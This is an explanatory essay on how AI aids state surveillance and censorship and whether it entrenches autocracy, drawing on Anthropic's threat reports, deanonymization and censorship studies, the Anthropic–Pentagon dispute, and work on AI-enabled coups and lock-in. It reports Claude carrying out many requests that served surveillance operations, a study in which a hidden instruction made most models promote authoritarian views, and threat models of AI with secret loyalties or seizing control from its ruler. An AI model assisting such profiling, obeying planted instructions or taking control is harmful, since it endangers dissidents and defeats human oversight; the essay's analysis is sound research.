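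The largest case of tool-building was in Mali, where a single consultant used Claude in place of an engineering team to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and phone calls, recognises a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on it. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the software's check for a court order removed. Claude designed the software but did not analyse the intercepted data.

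Two Iranian units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude for surveillance. One used it to build tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social network users. The other, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At five seconds per tweet, one person could read them all in about 27 working days, although working out how the accounts were connected would take longer. AI therefore probably saved this unit weeks or months on a job that people could have done without it.

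The labor saving may have been larger at a Chinese desk that gathers intelligence on religious groups. Anthropic's overview describes a unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. But the detailed account describes only one operator doing the work of a team, and gives no earlier staff numbers. The operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, Tibetan exiles and people connected to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, using a standard template that covered each target's scandals and "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage.

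A student at a Chinese police academy used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Control could mean stopping them from taking a grievance to the authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews, or monitoring their movements and messages. The case is the clearest example of a language model helping to choose targets, because the output listed specific measures for particular people. Anthropic does not report whether the police acted on the guidance.

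AI can also supply a skill that an operation lacks. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to process messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups in order to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator looked for people who might be vulnerable because they had money trouble or relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

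Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it chose which cases to publish. It can see only what passes through its own service, so the cases don't show how common such work is. Some attributions are tentative. For example, the company has low confidence in its view that a contractor for Chinese state security ran the Syrian operation. Outside reporting supports another case. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a product from the surveillance vendor S2T that closely matches what Anthropic found.

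Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, none of the surveillance cases involved the company's most powerful models. Klein's claim fits the groups in these cases, which the same governments had pursued for years, but it is less convincing for individuals within those groups. When a dossier costs almost nothing, an office can afford to compile them on less prominent people too. The Chinese religious desk, for example, had files on both a cardinal and a college instructor.

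### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Pseudonyms have long protected critics because identifying the writer takes an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes that protection. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web and either named the person or gave no answer. It named 226 people (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

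People who publish their real names are easier to find than people who are hiding, so the agent would identify fewer careful dissidents. But Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real cases. A police force could run the agent on 10,000 anonymous accounts for at most $40,000, and if the rate does carry over, it would get about 740 wrong names. If the police treated those names as proof, they would punish people for posts they never wrote. Police who hold phone registrations and platform records could check the guesses against them, and could probably identify more people than the researchers did.

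A government doesn't need an American company's model to identify people from text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models could identify real people from 822 artificial interview transcripts based on public facts about them. The five best configurations each identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of the transcripts, and two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of transcripts where models had identified the person, at least one model still did so in 85 percent after masking.

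### A model trained on intercepted conversations

The Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has trained its own language model on the communications of people under Israeli occupation. It collected about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations between Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which a model could learn even from ordinary phone calls with no intelligence value. The unit wanted officers to be able to ask the model about named individuals. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had begun using it.

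The Israeli army was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these tools had significantly increased arrests in the West Bank, partly because commanders who knew no Arabic could now search the material themselves. One source described a division commander who wanted 100 arrests a month. The army declined to answer detailed questions and said professionals oversee its use of such tools to ensure maximum accuracy. The intelligence sources were less worried about accuracy than about the number of arrests. Israel can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month terms, and several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone, so a model that finds more angry messages can lead to more detentions even if it reads every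 one correctly.

### Censoring by meaning

Older censorship software blocks posts that contain words on a list. Schneier calls this method "coarse and easy to bypass". Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Censors can add that phrase to the list, but users will invent another.

A filter based on meaning analyses the whole post. Engineers either train it on posts that human censors have labelled or give a language model a description of what to remove. The software then scores each new post, and the platform deletes those above a threshold or sends them to a human reviewer. The filter can flag a post that uses an unfamiliar nickname if the rest of the post makes the subject clear, and it can pass a post that uses a forbidden word innocently.

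China applies the same approach to chatbots. Article 4 of its rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

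In China, companies do the censoring and the regulator checks their work. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, quotes the regulator's description of a 2025 campaign in which firms tuned their "semantic recognition models" to block political and pornographic content more accurately. Users may never notice that a chatbot is censoring, because it can give a short or false answer, whereas the author of a deleted post knows it was removed.

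### Testing how models answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The American models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese weapons scientist.

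Regulation is the most likely explanation for most of the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it. Censored training data could also contribute, because Chinese websites contain little about banned subjects. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between asking the same model in Chinese and in English, and it shrank on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, although one model is weak evidence.

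Newer tests show that Chinese models differ widely. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often 19 models comply with requests to write about ordinary political claims and about claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the ordinary requests and 18 percent of the critical ones. The company behind Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 critical prompts with a separate filter before the model could answer. Downloading a model and running it privately avoids such a filter, but not refusals learned in training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found no distinctively political pattern of refusal among Chinese models as a group. However, their refusal rates for the same political activity depended on whether the request concerned China, a difference that a test covering only politics in general would miss.

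State control of the media can also affect models that the state doesn't regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when the conversation was in Chinese. This is probably because Chinese state media supply much of the Chinese text that companies train their models on.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for a general preference for authoritarian rule, which is different from censorship of particular subjects. The tests were psychological questionnaires developed for people, hypothetical situations in which the model had to choose an action, and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues. All the models agreed with many authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but only about 1 to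 8 percent of their answers to the realistic requests endorsed authoritarian views. Scores on the multiple-choice questionnaires did not predict behaviour on the realistic requests at all, so they are poor evidence of what users will read.

A model's country of origin did not predict its score either. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because *AuAu* tested attitudes, in English, and not whether models withhold facts about China. Einwiller and colleagues then added a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views, as any company or ministry that runs a chatbot could. The instruction made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5, so a government that wants a propaganda chatbot can use almost any model.

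### When companies refuse

AI companies can restrain surveillance through the usage policies their customers accept. Anthropic's policy forbids surveilling or profiling people without their consent, and building files on activists, journalists and dissidents. The company enforces it by training Claude to refuse such requests and by looking for accounts that break the rules. In the September cases, Claude refused some requests for profiling and propaganda but carried out many other requests that served the same operations.

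Anthropic banned every account it connected to the surveillance cases. A ban interrupts an analyst who needs the model every day, at least until the analyst finds another one, but it does much less against someone who has already built a tool. In Mali, the intelligence service runs Lakana 360 on its own computers with a different language model, so the platform kept working after the ban ended the consultant's access to Claude. Klein told Axios that other actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

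A refusal can also fail because another company sells the same product. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, but the Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud service, according to +972 Magazine.

The largest dispute over such limits is between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit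 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). For example, Ball says that federal agencies can legally buy bulk data about Americans, which AI can match with anonymous social media accounts. A promise to stay within the law would not rule this out.

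*Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. There is a serious argument for this refusal, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a military that depends on a company's software has reason to worry if the company can choose which lawful missions to support. But Parnell's assurance does not bind later officials, whereas a contract term would have given Anthropic grounds to object.

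Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026) points out that the disputed limit protects only Americans. Anthropic had accepted every other lawful national-security use except fully autonomous weapons, so the limit would not have stopped the department from using Claude for lawful mass surveillance abroad.

The courts have split over the two separate legal designations the government relied on. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block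 work the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

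## Whether AI surveillance keeps rulers in power, and for how long

### Protests and police purchases in China

Police forces buy AI surveillance partly because they expect it to prevent unrest. Its effect is hard to measure because they buy the most where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could show more protests in the cities with the most face recognition even if the software worked. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used variation in the weather to get around this problem.

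The four economists matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with police contracts for face recognition. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, specified a system covering at least 30 million people. Police bought the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases there rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

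To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. On those days, local weather affects whether people in a given prefecture protest too, and the police can't control the weather. If face recognition suppresses unrest, favourable weather should lead to less unrest in prefectures where the police have already bought more of the software.

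When the police's stock of face recognition was one standard deviation larger, the effect of favourable weather was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in the combined stock of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. This fits the idea that video is of little use until a person or software analyses it.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Police purchases are not random like the weather, so police who buy face recognition may also do other things that discourage protest. In checks for this, Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, and that adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result.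 They could not check for some other differences, such as the number of informers. About a quarter of the episodes were protests and the rest were public demands and threats, but the results were similar for each type.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports Feldstein's claim that AI saves labour in repression. Companies that won a first police contract from an area with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helps pay for better AI, which makes repression more effective.

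Beraja and colleagues warn that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI, at least so far. Their study shows that face recognition makes local unrest rarer, but most local unrest never threatens the central government, so the result does not show that face recognition keeps the Communist Party in power.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and attributes much of the rise to AI. Yet protesters forced out the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal, and Hungarian voters unseated a powerful incumbent. None of these governments had a system like China's, so these cases show only that having some digital repression is not enough to keep a ruler in power.

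### What a ruler can learn from the data

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known case that AI favours dictators in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information in one place but could not process it all, so they often made worse decisions than societies that left choices to many people. AI can process huge amounts of information centrally, and machine learning often works better with more data. Harari concluded that concentrating information, once the main weakness of dictatorships, could become their main advantage.

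Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a dictatorship's data are distorted because officials report what their superiors want to hear and citizens hide what they think. Software trained on such data can present the ruler's own assumptions as facts and make the public seem content until a crisis shows otherwise. Democracies suffer more from polarisation and disinformation, but elections and a free press help them discover mistakes.

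The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater, because people had learned to hide their views. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people said what they really thought, and more data did not easily fix this. Rulers had ways to learn what people were hiding before AI, such as the petition systems and officials-only opinion polls mentioned in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

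Harari and his critics are partly discussing different tasks. Cameras can recognise protesters and phones can reveal where their owners go, even if those people hide their views. But a ruler who wants to know whether people will accept higher fuel prices needs them to be honest. AI can therefore help a government find its known opponents without helping it notice that a policy has caused widespread anger. Yang's result may also apply less to today's language models, because companies train them on text from many countries, not only on censored posts.

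### The calibration dilemma

Predicting who will cause trouble is harder than recognising a known opponent. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction forces rulers into a "calibration dilemma". A low decision threshold produces false positives that may provoke a backlash, while a high one produces false negatives that leave real opponents free.

Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers of an opposition movement. A test that is 99 percent accurate for both organisers and everyone else finds 990 of the organisers, but it also wrongly flags 99,990 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged are organisers. The government could raise the threshold until the test wrongly flags only 1,000 people, but the test might then find only 500 organisers. The third row of the table shows what happens if the government instead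 uses a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors on everyone the first test flagged.

| Hypothetical test | Organisers found | Organisers missed | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent accurate | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Two 99 percent tests in turn | 980 | 20 | about 1,000 |

Running a second test on the people flagged by the first nearly removes the dilemma, and it need not take much time or money. A thousand officers spending two hours per person could check about 100,000 flagged people in about five weeks. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 per profile for an AI agent to search the web. At that price, a search on everyone flagged would cost about $400,000.

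The weak point is assuming that the errors are unrelated. If the first test flags a teacher because she reads banned news and has a cousin in the movement, a second test using the same records will probably flag her too. A useful second test needs new evidence, such as the contents of her phone. That can work if she has already organised something, but if the government wants to know who will organise a protest next year, the phone may contain no evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian also note that people adapt, for example by wearing masks, using coded language or moving to private chats.

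A ruler may also tolerate false positives. The authorities in Xinjiang sent most of the people their platform flagged in one week to camps, and showed little sign of worrying about mistakes. A test can also deter people even if it is wrong about most of those it flags. With the first test in the table, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics is still much safer.

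The public may tolerate errors too. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports that survey respondents found false positives in the screening of air and sea passengers surprisingly acceptable. But a mistake in passenger screening usually does far less harm than one in Xinjiang, and people may be less forgiving when a mistake sends a relative to a camp. Rulers can tolerate errors most easily when the errors fall on a minority that cannot fight back.

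When errors fall on the majority, Anastasopoulos and Lian expect "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, meets a backlash and abruptly loosens it. Their example is China's zero-covid policy. After nearly three years of strict controls, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The case is only partly relevant, because lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods without trying to predict who was a dissident, and economic strain also contributed to the reversal. Misjudging the threshold also hurt the government without removing it from power.

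Anastasopoulos told the University of Georgia that much of AI's power comes from people's belief that it sees everything, which he calls a bluff. He hopes that people will be less afraid once they understand its limits. Whether they will be depends on how good the system is. Knowing how to avoid cameras may help a careful organiser, but the threat is real if a test finds 99 percent of organisers.

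### Replacing the people who can refuse

A government that has found its opponents still needs people to arrest them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes this objection to claims that surveillance is all-powerful, arguing that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Such refusals have brought down governments. In February 1979, Iran's army declared itself neutral in the revolution, and the last government the Shah had appointed collapsed the same day.

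*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) draws on an essay Gunitsky wrote with Schneier and describes two ways AI could free rulers from their dependence on subordinates. Rulers could use it to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa argues that autocrats will use AI to root out officials who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate. China has already tried using AI to monitor officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials can therefore resist this kind of surveillance, although a ruler who feared a coup might push harder for it than one who wanted to reduce corruption.

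Replacing state employees with AI is still mostly a plan. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Such agents could process permits and write reports, and they can also analyse intelligence, as Anthropic's surveillance cases showed. But no government has machines that can do most of the work of street police or prison guards. Military drones can kill, but holding a city also requires searching homes, guarding buildings and making arrests, and people still do nearly all of that. The Chinese police departments that bought face recognition hired fewer officers but did not stop hiring.

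If machines could do this work, a small group might be able to seize power as well as keep it. A general planning a coup today has to persuade other officers, any of whom may refuse or inform on him, but he would not need to if he had an obedient robot army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves rather than to the law, somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI powerful enough to help them take over. The remedies they discuss include rules for legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and giving several independent groups the means to stop a coup.

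Secret loyalties also endanger dictators. Gunitsky points out that rulers who replace officials with software come to depend on the engineers who maintain it, and that these rulers cannot judge the engineers' work. He and Schneier call the engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who sometimes removed the emperor. An engineer could delay an alert about a rebellion or keep a name off a watchlist.

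Most autocracies also need foreign suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will run the Emirates' flagship data centre. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers for several weeks. A ruler could reduce these risks by hiring competing teams of engineers or using models that run on local computers. The problem would also shrink if AI systems could maintain themselves. Gunitsky doubts this will happen soon, although a prominent researcher he spoke to expects it.

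Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from soldiers to everyone who works. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither states nor economies can function without human labour. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, even if nobody had planned a dictatorship.

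Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their rulers also depend less on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, and several have lasted for decades. But strikes by oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran. An economy run by AI would be harder to stop with strikes if it needed few workers. Today's economies are far from that point, since labour still receives about 60 percent of American national income, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

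### Could a tyranny become permanent?

Totalitarian regimes try to control nearly all of life. Every one so far has ended, softened or lasted less than a century. Some writers fear that advanced AI could make such a regime last for many generations or forever, which they call stable totalitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan set out much of the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He started from how past regimes had ended, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

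*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines what would be possible with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Together the two works suggest how AI might remove each of the main causes of a regime's end:

1. **Foreign intervention.** Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Caplan's main worry was a single world government, which would have no foreign enemies. AI could also give one state an overwhelming lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and warn of a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced systems.

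2. **The ruler's death.** After Stalin died, Khrushchev relaxed some of his controls. Caplan suggested that medicine might let dictators live much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution could instead store the ruler's values in an AI system and consult it about new questions. Error-correcting copies in many places would protect the data. If the working systems began to change their goals, the institution could restart an original copy or take a majority vote among many copies.

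3. **Social change.** Caplan thought that Soviet-style regimes softened partly because their leaders learned how much better life was in freer countries. If no freer country existed, nobody could make the comparison. A regime could also forbid ideas that might change its values, or even halt technological progress.

4. **Revolt.** A regime with an AI workforce would not need its subjects' labour or obedience. Its machines could outnumber any rebels, and it could cheaply watch everyone closely enough to stop them building powerful weapons or a rival organisation. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detectors could keep anyone who was not a true believer out of government.

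Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be a form of lock-in, in which an important feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They argue only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction.

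The claim that AI could keep a regime in power for thousands or even millions of years is extraordinary. A regime with a 1 percent chance of ending each year lasts 100 years on average. To have an even chance of surviving for 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual risk of about 0.07 percent, and for a million years, less than one in a million. No human government has come close to such stability. Supporters of the claim reply that past governments consisted of people who aged, quarrelled and changed their minds, whereas an AI institution could copy and test its members. That is a good reason not to rely on history alone, but nobody has yet built anything that shows such an institution would last.

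The argument also depends on AI reliably obeying the ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* says that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but that a solution should be possible with enough time and effort. If people build powerful AI without one, the AI could take control from the dictator, which probably wouldn't free the dictator's subjects. Even an obedient system would have to interpret the ruler's wishes in situations the ruler never imagined.

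The other main assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* is that the regime has uncontested economic and military dominance. The paper does not show how a regime would achieve this. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and advanced AI companies, and neither is close to dominating the other. That could change if AI research accelerated rapidly, but a country that saw a rival pulling ahead might copy its technology, sabotage its data centres or threaten war. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, but he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

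There are few published estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism, and they rest on personal judgement. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He called this guesswork. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5 percent but gives no figure. Caplan wrote before modern AI, so his estimates are little help in judging how much AI has changed the risk.

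The large gap between his conditional estimates shows how important he thought it was to keep rival states, so he opposed merging countries into larger unions. 80,000 Hours is less sure, because closer cooperation could help prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead propose spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many groups, so that none can pull far ahead.
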